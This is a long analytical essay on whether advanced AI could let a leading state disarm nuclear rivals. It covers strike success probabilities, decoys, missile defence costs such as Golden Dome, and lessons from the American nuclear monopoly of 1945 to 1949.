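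Suppose a country's weapons are spread over 200 separate targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With a 99.9% chance per target, it rises to 82%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995% per target.

In practice the failures might not be independent. A software fault or a convincing decoy could cause the attacker to miss many weapons at once. The attacker could test its satellites and missiles separately, but those tests would not show how well they would work together against an enemy trying to deceive them. AI doesn't remove this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that developers would have to train AI early-warning systems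 on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. An attacker's planning software would also lack real attacks to train on.

Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining all the sensor data into a picture accurate enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that even a vastly better computer could not do it. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Intractability results often concern exact answers or the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only a good approximation.

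Geist also argues that the defender can make the search harder by adding decoys and using AI to deceive the attacker. This part of the argument looks stronger because it does not depend on an absolute limit to computing. Pimpale's own cost-exchange ratio can favour the defender here. If a fake launcher costs less than the weapons needed to destroy it, the defender can keep adding fakes until the attacker runs short. The attacker can avoid this by telling the fakes from the real launchers. Winter-Levy thinks that algorithms trained on images of launchers, including some from parades in Beijing, could greatly shrink the area to be searched, but that would not by itself expose a good fake. Pimpale accepts that decoys remain a problem for every kind of satellite he considers, though they also take up the defender's money and staff.

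Fearon expects threatened states to find many other ways to protect their weapons. He passes on one suggestion, to move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. This wouldn't require advanced AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that simple measures, such as covering roads or driving launchers faster, can also greatly enlarge the area an attacker has to search.

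Pimpale replies that each of these measures has drawbacks for the defender. Satellites that detect exhaust gases might locate a truck beneath a net, and the defender would then have to build sealed tunnels or electric launchers. It might end up with an expensive network of fixed shelters and lose the freedom of movement that made mobile missiles attractive. Even so, he accepts that many launchers would plausibly survive in such a network. A country that wants to keep its threat of punishment may therefore still find the network worth building.

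### Command systems and hair triggers

An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Pimpale thinks that, of the ways to delay a launch on warning, AI could help most directly with cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but that their success is the hardest to guarantee. Winter-Levy sees the greatest uncertainty here and thinks a cyberattack would most plausibly give the rest of the operation more time. States protect these networks heavily and can use AI to defend them. An intruder who stayed inside one would risk being discovered, and the state might take the intrusion for the start of a war. Here too, the attacker could practise only on a model of the real system.

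In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that nuclear arsenals rely largely on old, simple technology. The weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable, but Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could defeat them. Fearon expects governments to respond by air-gapping these systems (physically separating them from outside networks) more strictly.

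Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells their commanders what to do if an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the leadership stopped responding.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments that feared AI could go further by letting more people order a launch, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. They call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because both would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Similarly, according to the *Texas National Security Review* article, states are likely to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are confident that their weapons would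 survive an attack. A leading state that seemed close to being able to disarm a rival might therefore find that rival harder to deter from firing and more likely to fire by mistake.

### How many surviving weapons would a leader accept?

Pimpale and Fearon set different standards for success. Fearon asks whether AI could remove any real possibility of nuclear retaliation, while Pimpale asks whether AI could limit the damage to a level the attacker would accept. AI might therefore meet Pimpale's standard but not Fearon's.

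In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described a similar division among nuclear strategists. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate it. American policy has long put more weight on damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from nuclear retaliation by destroying weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Its supporters see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

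The share of a rival's warheads that a first strike must destroy depends on this judgement. Suppose a leader values dominance at 100 units and expects each retaliatory warhead that lands to do 20 units of harm. The leader would break even if five warheads landed, so a strike on a force of 600 would have to destroy more than 99% of them, assuming that every surviving warhead reached its target. A leader who put the harm at only 2 units per warhead would break even at 50, and destroying 92% would be enough. If the rival expanded its force to 1,000 warheads, the thresholds would rise to 99.5% and 95%. A single missed submarine could carry more than five warheads, since Pimpale expects each submarine to carry 10 to 20 missiles.

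Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, suggested that a strike that destroyed 295 of 300 missiles might tempt a leader much more than one that left most of them intact. That seems right if the leader knows that only five will survive. But Lalwani asked whether an American president would trust an AI system that reported complete certainty about where China's weapons were. Even if the system was right, the president would have to risk hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on a result that nobody could fully test.

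Fearon thinks a deliberate attempt is unlikely, both for this reason and because the gain would rarely be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Goldstein and Salib describe how a state with AGI might want to use its advantage before its rivals catch up, which could make a planned attack more attractive.

Overconfidence could have the same effect. The *Texas National Security Review* article notes that people often overestimate a new technology early in its life. Without a realistic test, a careful leader should hesitate, but one with too much faith in AI might not discover the mistake until after the attack.

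Evidence could settle some of this disagreement, though not the question of how many surviving weapons an attacker should be willing to risk. If AI makes production much cheaper, the prices of satellites and rockets should fall before anyone finishes building the systems Pimpale describes. Progress in finding submarines may stay secret for longer. For now, the evidence supports Fearon's claim that AI could not guarantee a clean disarming strike against an alert nuclear power. It gives less reason to think that as many weapons would survive a strike as would today.

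Reducing that number, even if not to zero, could weaken China's threat. Pimpale suggests that a government that had lost most of its weapons but still had its cities might negotiate instead of retaliating. Chinese leaders might foresee this and give way before any attack. American leaders would still have to decide whether to risk their own cities on that prediction, unless they also had defences that could stop the last missiles.

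## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survived?

Suppose China had 600 warheads, roughly the Pentagon's estimate for 2025, and an American first strike destroyed 95% of them. Thirty would survive. If China fired all thirty and American missile defences stopped 90%, three would arrive on average. All thirty would arrive if there were no defences. If China fired all 600 without having been struck first, an average of sixty would get through the same defences.

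Let N be the number of warheads, k the chance that a warhead survives the first strike, and m the chance that a surviving warhead gets past the defences. The average number that arrive is N × k × m. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none arrives is

(1 − km)^N.

In the example, km is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so the chance that none of the 600 weapons gets through is 0.995^600, or about 5%. Even after eliminating 99.5% of the arsenal, the United States would have about a 95% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

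| Share destroyed by the first strike | Share of survivors stopped by defences | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 0% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

For a 95% chance that no warhead arrives, km, the chance that any one warhead survives the strike and gets past the defences, has to fall to about 1 in 11,700. If the strike destroyed 95% of the warheads, the defences would have to stop 99.83% of the rest. Russia would be harder still. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces until February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. If 1 in 200 of those got through, about eight would arrive.

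The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, and concludes that only a nearly perfect defence gives decisive protection. President Trump promised in May 2025 that his planned missile shield would protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*. A 99% defence would fit that description, but it would let through six of 600 warheads if no first strike had reduced their number.

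### When failures come together

The formula assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Submarines break that assumption, because an attacker who misses a submarine misses every warhead aboard. Suppose the United States destroys everything on land but has only an even chance of finding and destroying the one Chinese submarine at sea, which carries 60 warheads. The average number of surviving warheads is still 30, but the actual number is either zero or 60. If all 60 survive, about six get past a 90% defence.

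The chance that no warhead arrives is now about 50%, ten times better than before. A cautious leader may still consider this a worse gamble, since failure would mean losing several cities. Improving the defence from 90% to 95% would raise that chance only to about 52%, because some of the 60 warheads would probably still get through if the submarine launched them. To improve the odds much more, the attacker would have to get better at finding the submarine.

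Defences can also fail all at once. A system with a 90% success rate could stop about nine of every ten warheads in each attack, or it could stop every warhead in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth, when the rival's decoys fool it. Against thirty surviving warheads, both systems let three through on average, but the second has a 90% chance of stopping all thirty and a 10% chance of stopping none. If the Pentagon tests its interceptors one at a time, either system could produce the same record of hits and misses.

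### Forty-four interceptors

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now protecting the continental United States from intercontinental missiles. Satellites and radars track an incoming warhead, and an interceptor rocket from Alaska or California carries a small "kill vehicle" into space to collide with it. The attempt takes place during the midcourse phase, when the warhead is coasting above the atmosphere. For a North Korean missile flying to the United States, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The system has 44 interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, published after a May 2026 budget estimate, describes that number as too few for even a moderate attack.

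The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 interceptor tests since 1999, a success rate of 55%. It expects operators to fire four or five interceptors at each object they can't rule out as a warhead. If each shot has an independent 55% chance of hitting, four would stop a warhead about 96% of the time. But at four per warhead, 44 interceptors would cover only 11 of the 30 warheads that survived, leaving 19 unopposed.

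Firing eight interceptors at a warhead would stop it about 99.83% of the time, the rate the earlier calculation called for, if each had an independent 55% chance of success. Thirty surviving warheads would require 240 interceptors, which would cost about $17 billion at the present price of roughly $70 million each. Operators could use fewer than two per warhead on average by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss ("shoot-look-shoot"). But the Pentagon has never tested the system this way, and the American Physical Society doubts that its sensors can reliably confirm that a warhead has been destroyed.

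The larger problem is that the 55% comes from tests the Pentagon scripted for success, according to the same study. In every hit, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental-range missiles, and none involved several missiles at once. When testers added decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Extra shots will not help if every interceptor chases the same decoy or shares a design flaw. The study concludes that the system's capability will probably remain low for the next 15 years, even against North Korea, and it does not assess defences against the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces.

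The Pentagon is developing a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, which will carry several kill vehicles. Its manufacturer says it has passed two key tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to an August report by Novelly (2026), *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. More kill vehicles would allow more attempts per rocket but would not show which object was the warhead.

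Missile defence has done better in wartime against shorter-range missiles, but that experience is hard to apply to intercontinental ones. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel and its partners intercepted perhaps 60% to 80% of those that did not fail on their own. The defenders had advance warning, and the missiles carried conventional explosives. An intercontinental warhead travels more than twice as fast as those missiles. Even a defence that intercepted 80% of warheads would let six of the thirty surviving weapons through.

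### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from every adversary, including Russia and China. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit a missile in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. During this phase the missile is bright, so it is easy to see, and has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

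A boost-phase interceptor has to be close to the missile at launch, but satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so most are out of reach at any given moment. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system carrying out Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles launched together, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The interceptors would cost $743 billion, about 60% of the total, partly because each would stay in orbit for only five years.

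Other assumptions give much higher numbers. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025), a short assessment by two leaders of the American Physical Society study, reports that study's estimate that defending the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors. Such missiles burn out in about three minutes, which leaves interceptors less time to reach them. Building and launching the initial 40,000 could cost about $1 trillion.

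The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their current forces, but that conclusion applies to an intact arsenal. If an American first strike left China with ten missiles, the system might be large enough, at least on paper. The American Physical Society set this possibility aside as a matter of policy, but it recognised that people may value a limited defence for helping a preemptive attack or reducing the damage in a war. A rival has to worry about the defence and the first strike together, even if the defence would fail on its own.

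The Pentagon's actual plan is smaller and partly secret. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and dismisses the higher estimates. In Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), David Mosher of the CBO replied that the programme office had refused to meet his staff, and that the CBO had priced the president's order rather than the Pentagon's plan.

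The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein announced the programme's priorities in September 2026. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The second, due in 2035, will depend on new technologies such as directed energy. The space interceptors have passed only ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes Guetlein telling lawmakers that the Pentagon will not produce the interceptors if it can't do so affordably.

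A test in July 2026 shot down every target, and Guetlein took this as proof that the defences would work. But DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Brian Gibson saying that the tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons. This is useful progress, but it reveals little about how the interceptors would cope with an attack by a determined nuclear power. Funding is also uncertain. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that the next large instalment was unlikely to come through, and Guetlein had already warned that the effort would probably end without extra funding.

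### What would have to become cheaper

Whether a rival can defeat a shield by building more missiles depends on the cost-exchange ratio between missiles and interceptors. If the defender fires n interceptors at every suspicious object, each warhead travels with d convincing decoys and each interceptor costs I, the price of stopping a warhead is

n × (1 + d) × I.

If a missile with one warhead costs China $50 million, and the United States needs four of its present $70 million interceptors to stop it, the interceptors cost $280 million, more than five times as much as the missile. If each warhead has nine convincing decoys, the United States needs 40 interceptors, which cost $2.8 billion. The price of an interceptor would then have to fall to $1.25 million for the defence to cost no more than the missile. If American sensors could pick out the decoys, a price of $12.5 million would be low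 enough, so better sensors would be worth as much as a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors.

A first strike shifts the cost ratio in the attacker's favour. If it destroys 95% of China's missiles, China has to build 20 more for one more to survive, which costs $1 billion. Even if nine decoys accompany each warhead, the United States could match China's spending if interceptors cost $25 million, which would require less than a threefold price cut. This calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because the attacker also has to pay for the weapons that destroy the other 19 missiles. China would also do better to buy missiles that are harder to find than more of the kind that the strike usually destroys.

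The gap is wider for interceptors in space. The CBO's figures imply that the system needs 780 satellites for each missile it can engage at once. At $22 million each, those satellites would cost about $17 billion, and they need replacing every five years. Even if China had to spend $1 billion for each additional surviving missile, the satellites would have to become about 17 times cheaper to match that cost. Cheaper rockets alone would not be enough, since launches account for less than 5% of the cost of the space layer.

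Pimpale thinks AI could make such a system affordable. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands of cheap ones on the ground, within normal superpower defence budgets. At the CBO's price and five-year lifetime, replacing the satellites alone would cost $440 billion a year. Cutting the price by half would reduce that to $220 billion. A tenfold cut would reduce it to $44 billion, close to the $43 billion in the regular American missile defence request for 2026. Pimpale's case depends heavily on the tenfold cut, but the rocket companies' accounts he cites better support a smaller one.

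### Ways past a shield

Decoys work well in midcourse because, with no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space. The American Physical Society explains that the attacking country can make balloons that resemble the warhead, or hide the warhead in a balloon so that it resembles the decoys. To the kill vehicle's sensors, the objects appear only as points of light until the last few seconds before impact. AI might detect small differences that present software misses, especially if it could combine data from many kinds of sensor, but it can't detect a difference that none of the sensors recorded.

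An AI leader could test missile defences in a way it could not test a disarming strike, by firing interceptors at its own missiles as often as it could afford to. Each test now costs $200 million to $300 million, and the Pentagon has run only 20 in 25 years. Cheaper hardware could allow many more. But the leader would still have to guess what the rival's decoys were like, because the rival could keep the real ones secret.

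Boost-phase interceptors avoid most decoys, but a rival could launch many missiles at once or program them to swerve. It could also attack the satellites or the radars that guide ground-based interceptors. The American Physical Society adds that nuclear explosions high above the Earth could blind both radars and infrared sensors. A country with only a few surviving weapons might have to use some of them this way, leaving fewer for cities even if the attack on the defences succeeded.

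Other weapons do not follow the path that present defences are designed to cover. Manoeuvring warheads and hypersonic gliders can change course in flight, and orbital weapons can approach from unexpected directions. China reportedly tested a glider on an orbital path in 2021. Russia has announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Space-based interceptors could not stop Poseidon, however cheap or accurate they became, because it travels underwater.

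In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues, partly on the basis of such alternatives, that AGI will create neither a perfect defence nor a reliable disarming strike. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear equal.

The alternatives force the AI leader to build several different defences, any one of which might fail, but they do not guarantee retaliation. A drone like Poseidon must also survive the first strike and receive its orders, and any undersea sensors the leader builds to hunt submarines could help find it. Pimpale expects the AI leader to adapt faster, but still accepts that keeping some ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defence against it.

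Russia and China have had a head start in countering American missile defences. The American Physical Society notes that a major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and deploy, so military planners prepare for defences that don't exist yet, and they tend to assume the worst. Fear of missile defences was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. China now appears to be building hundreds of new silos, and Lamb and Grego warn that Golden Dome may lead to another arms race now that New START's limits are gone. If China doubled its force to 1,200 warheads, the average number that survived an American attack and got past American defences would rise from three to six, unless the defences intercepted 95% of the surviving warheads instead of 90%.

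### How much damage would a leader accept?

A 95% chance of escaping all harm is a very strict standard, and an American president might settle for less. The leader in the earlier example values dominance at 100 units and breaks even when five warheads arrive. With a defence that stops 90% of warheads, 50 could survive the first strike, so the strike would have to destroy only 92% of a 600-warhead force, instead of the more than 99% needed to meet the 95% standard. Each warhead could have about a 1 in 120 chance of surviving the strike and getting through the defence, roughly a hundred times the 1 in 11,700 allowed under the stricter standard.

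The average number of warheads that arrive is only part of the risk. If three arrive on average, and whether one gets through doesn't affect the others, there is still about an 8% chance that more than five will arrive. With the all-or-nothing defence, there is a 10% chance that all thirty will. Two leaders who expect the same average damage could reasonably choose differently if one is more afraid of the worst case.

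The value of winning can matter as much as the quality of the defence. Suppose the president believes that China is close to superintelligence and that losing the race would mean subjugation, so that winning is worth 400 units instead of 100. The break-even point then rises to 20 warheads, and a defence would need to stop only a third of the thirty surviving warheads, a far lower share than Israel and its partners achieved against Iran.

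This arithmetic assumes that the twentieth warhead would be no worse than the first, which is doubtful. The American Physical Society expects multiple large nuclear explosions over cities to be a catastrophe for all humanity, and a country that had lost 20 cities might have no functioning government left to use its dominance. Even so, Pimpale expects authoritarian governments and countries already at war to be more willing to accept losses. China's threat to fire thirty surviving warheads could therefore deter an American government that felt secure, but not one that believed China was about to win.

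## What did the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 allow and prevent?

The missile shields and submarine-hunting networks an AI leader would need do not exist yet, but the American nuclear monopoly is one fairly close historical case of a state holding a decisive new weapon alone. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union also had no serious means of attacking American territory. But it had a very large army within reach of Western Europe, and American planners expected to lose most of the continent if war broke out.

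### Few bombs, and few ways to deliver them

The Department of Energy (1993) declassified the size of the American stockpile for these years.

| Year | Weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The air force could not have used even these bombs quickly. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour during the monopoly, reports that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and that all the teams together could ready only two a day. At that rate, fifty bombs would have taken 25 days. Until the middle of that year, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, all B-29s based in New Mexico that had to move to airfields abroad before they could reach Soviet targets.

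Late in 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target. Over 303 runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) away, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

Stalin knew how small the American arsenal was because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed him the information, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

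### Western Europe as a hostage

In 1948 the Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within thirty days of mobilising. The United States had the equivalent of two divisions in Germany, both on occupation duty, and could call on about ten more around the world. In November President Truman approved a policy paper, NSC 20/4, which estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other estimates were as short as two months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but probably not by enough to change the outcome.

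Atomic bombs would not have stopped the Soviet army. In May 1949, a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. "Offtackle", the war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that December, also assumed that bombing would not halt the Soviet offensives. Under the plan, the Western allies would abandon most of the continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had against Germany. Fragmentary surviving Soviet evidence suggests that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined much the same war.

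The Soviet Union could therefore punish the United States by seizing Western Europe, without attacking American territory. American leaders had just fought a world war partly to keep one hostile power from controlling Europe's industry, and NSC 20/4 called that prospect an "unacceptable threat". Even if American bombers had reached every city on their target list, they would not have stopped the Soviet Union from taking Europe. This punishment would have been slower and less certain than nuclear retaliation, since the United States might have retaken Europe after several years of fighting. But Europeans would have suffered much of the harm, and the United States could not have spared them by building more bombs of the same kind.

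### What the United States wanted and what it got

Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react, according to *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* from American Foreign Relations. His government never worked out how to use the bomb to win concessions, and he never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with it. American officials hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more pliable without anyone having to mention it.

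At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, instead took a deliberately hard line. Stalin feared that a concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. He kept his hold on Eastern Europe, and two weeks after Hiroshima he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

The United States also failed to make its monopoly last. It tried to buy up the world's known uranium, but the Soviet Union had its own deposits and could get more from Czechoslovakia. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs and the United Nations would control nuclear industry everywhere. In *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the political scientist George Quester notes that a cynic could see a lasting American advantage in this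 offer, because if the agreement had ever collapsed, the only country that had already built a bomb would probably have won the race to rearm. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Stalin gave way more readily when the United States refused him something new. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945 and dropped the request when Truman refused. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran, two months after the agreed date, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The bomb may have contributed to this caution, but so may Soviet wartime losses. The monopoly seems to have been more useful for preventing new Soviet gains than for reversing existing ones.

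### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to form a West German state from their occupation zones. Stalin saw this as a direct threat, because a revived Germany would join a Western bloc only three years after the Soviet Union had defeated it with enormous losses. When the Western powers announced a new currency in June, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and waterways to the Western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped either to reopen negotiations over Germany's future or to force the Western powers out of the city.

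If Stalin had waited for his scientists' first nuclear test, which was about a year away, the West German state would already have existed. As in the cases Mazarr and colleagues studied, a government that thought its position was getting worse proved hard to deter.

The United States and Britain supplied the city by air. In July Truman also sent B-29s to Europe, which Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in these years. None of the aircraft could carry atomic weapons, and Soviet leaders probably knew it. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that they learned nothing new from the deployment in any case, because they already assumed a war with the United States would turn nuclear.

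Soviet forces could have done much more to defeat the airlift. They could have seriously weakened it without firing a shot by jamming its radar, but Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed air traffic into Berlin. The blockade was also partial. American intelligence reported in October 1948 that trade with the East still met most of the Western sectors' needs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than another foreign ministers' meeting. That meeting confirmed Western access to the city, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

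The Berlin airlift defeated the Soviet blockade, but only because the Soviet Union did not use force to stop it. Whether the American nuclear monopoly coerced Soviet leaders therefore depends largely on why they held back.

One reading is that Soviet leaders feared a nuclear war. Stalin belittled the bomb in public, but he told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. Six days after the full blockade of Berlin began, and before the B-29s arrived, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* takes this view, though it concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

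On the other reading, the monopoly had little coercive effect. It did not prevent the Berlin blockade or win concessions over Eastern Europe. Some scholars go further and argue that it encouraged Stalin to take risks. He also had reasons besides the bomb to avoid a war, such as American industrial power.

Holloway accepts part of each account. He thinks the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force and less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared both a war and a reputation for giving in. His view fits the record better than either account alone. It also suggests that a rival that feared an AI leader's power might avoid a fight but refuse to cooperate on anything else.

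### Why the United States did not attack first

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war to keep it from getting the bomb. Blackwell explains in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, that Russell would have accepted a one-sided nuclear war to prevent a later one in which both sides had the weapons. Winston Churchill made similar arguments while he was out of office. In the United States, General Orval Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lectured there in favour of an attack, and LeMay and the mathematician John von Neumann, among others, sometimes favoured one.

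Quester finds it remarkable how few responsible people raised the idea of preventive war. But Gian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread and influenced military planning. He adds that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans believed in never striking the first blow. Marc Trachtenberg, whose work an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable discusses, also argues that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars think. If leaders avoided the subject in public, counting only open advocates would understate its support. Still, the government never adopted preventive war as policy.

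In his report for the Office of Net Assessment, Quester concludes that the main reason for American restraint was moral, since Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. He finds the usual explanations incomplete. American experts overestimated how long the Soviet bomb would take, but a threat ten years away can still justify action. The arsenal was small, but Truman could have spent more on it. Western armies were weak because the West had chosen to let them shrink. Many people believed that bombing could not force a country to surrender, even though Japan had just surrendered after being bombed.

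His replies on the arsenal and the armies explain why the United States could have been stronger by 1948, but they do not make an attack that year more attractive. A president who ordered one would have had at most fifty bombs, crews who could not hit their targets and an almost undefended Europe. Moral aversion may have kept the idea from being seriously considered, but anyone who did consider it would have had to account for the Soviet army.

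If fear of losing Europe was enough to restrain Truman, the weaker Soviet Union could still effectively threaten to punish the only country with a decisive weapon. But if moral aversion restrained him, the restraint depended on who had the bomb. Quester leans towards the moral explanation and suspects that the world would have been in much greater trouble if any other country had held the monopoly. The historical evidence isn't enough to fully separate the two explanations, because no American president tested the Soviet threat by attacking.

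### How far the comparison holds for AI

An AI leader might escape some of the limits that the United States faced. Owning the bomb did not help American scientists invent better weapons faster, and the Soviet Union, which was determined and had good spies, caught up in four years. An intelligence recursion, however, could widen an AI leader's advantage. The bomb also left the Soviet army in place, whereas subnuclear dominance would include the power to defeat an army. With that power, the United States might have protected Western Europe and had much less to fear from Soviet punishment.

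In other respects an AI leader would be easier to punish than the United States was. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and could not hit American cities, whereas Russia and China now can. The United States had shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that its new weapon worked, but an AI leader that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to trust an operation that, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse.

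A rival's spying could help or hurt the leader. Fuchs's reports let Stalin be stubborn with some confidence, because he knew the United States had too few bombs to win a war with them alone. A government that couldn't tell how far its rival's AI had advanced would lack that reassurance. It might give way sooner, or attack while it still could.

The short monopoly helps explain the small stockpile, because the United States needed time to turn an invention into usable power. It had 13 bombs two years after Hiroshima and 170 when the monopoly ended. By 1952 it had 841, and that November it tested a hydrogen device with more than twice the explosive power of the 1949 stockpile. If the Soviet Union had not built a bomb until 1953, an American president might have thought that an air attack could cripple Soviet industry and military supplies before the Soviet army conquered much of Europe.

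The Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet bomb to take several years longer than it did. An AI leader could also overestimate how long its rival would take to catch up, and it would face the same delay between having the technology and having enough weapons. Pimpale estimates that this delay would be two to five years for a disarming strike. By that estimate, a one-year lead would be too short unless the AI also greatly sped up manufacturing.

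## What could weaker states still do to a dominant AI power?

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that could not have held off a determined great power without another great power's protection. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that North Korea no longer needs such an ally, because an invader would risk losing some of its own cities. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they do not make an invasion any safer. They also have not given it any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

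Residual retaliation is the harm that weaker states could still inflict on a dominant power. Fearon expects them to keep this ability after advanced AI arrives. If AI put the United States as far ahead of China as it now is of North Korea, American leaders would still have to expect that they could lose cities if they invaded China.

North Korea is evidence that a poor state can protect itself by putting something its enemies value at risk. It's weaker evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons, because other things could also have deterred an invasion. Fearon himself notes that the North could devastate Seoul, the nearby South Korean capital, with conventional missiles. China fought on North Korea's side in the Korean War, and nobody invaded the North between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006.

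### Wrestling and auctions

Fearon takes from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He compares earlier great-power conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the side that cares more has an advantage that the other side's tanks and factories can't cancel.

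Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez much the same, describing a "balance of nerves" rather than a balance of power. He gave the example of Russia, whose leaders can always add to the risk of nuclear escalation over matters they care about enough, even though the American economy is about 15 times larger.

The auction can be written as a simple rule. Let V be what a state gains by prevailing in a crisis instead of giving way, and D how much worse off a nuclear war would leave it than giving way. It should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

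V / (V + D).

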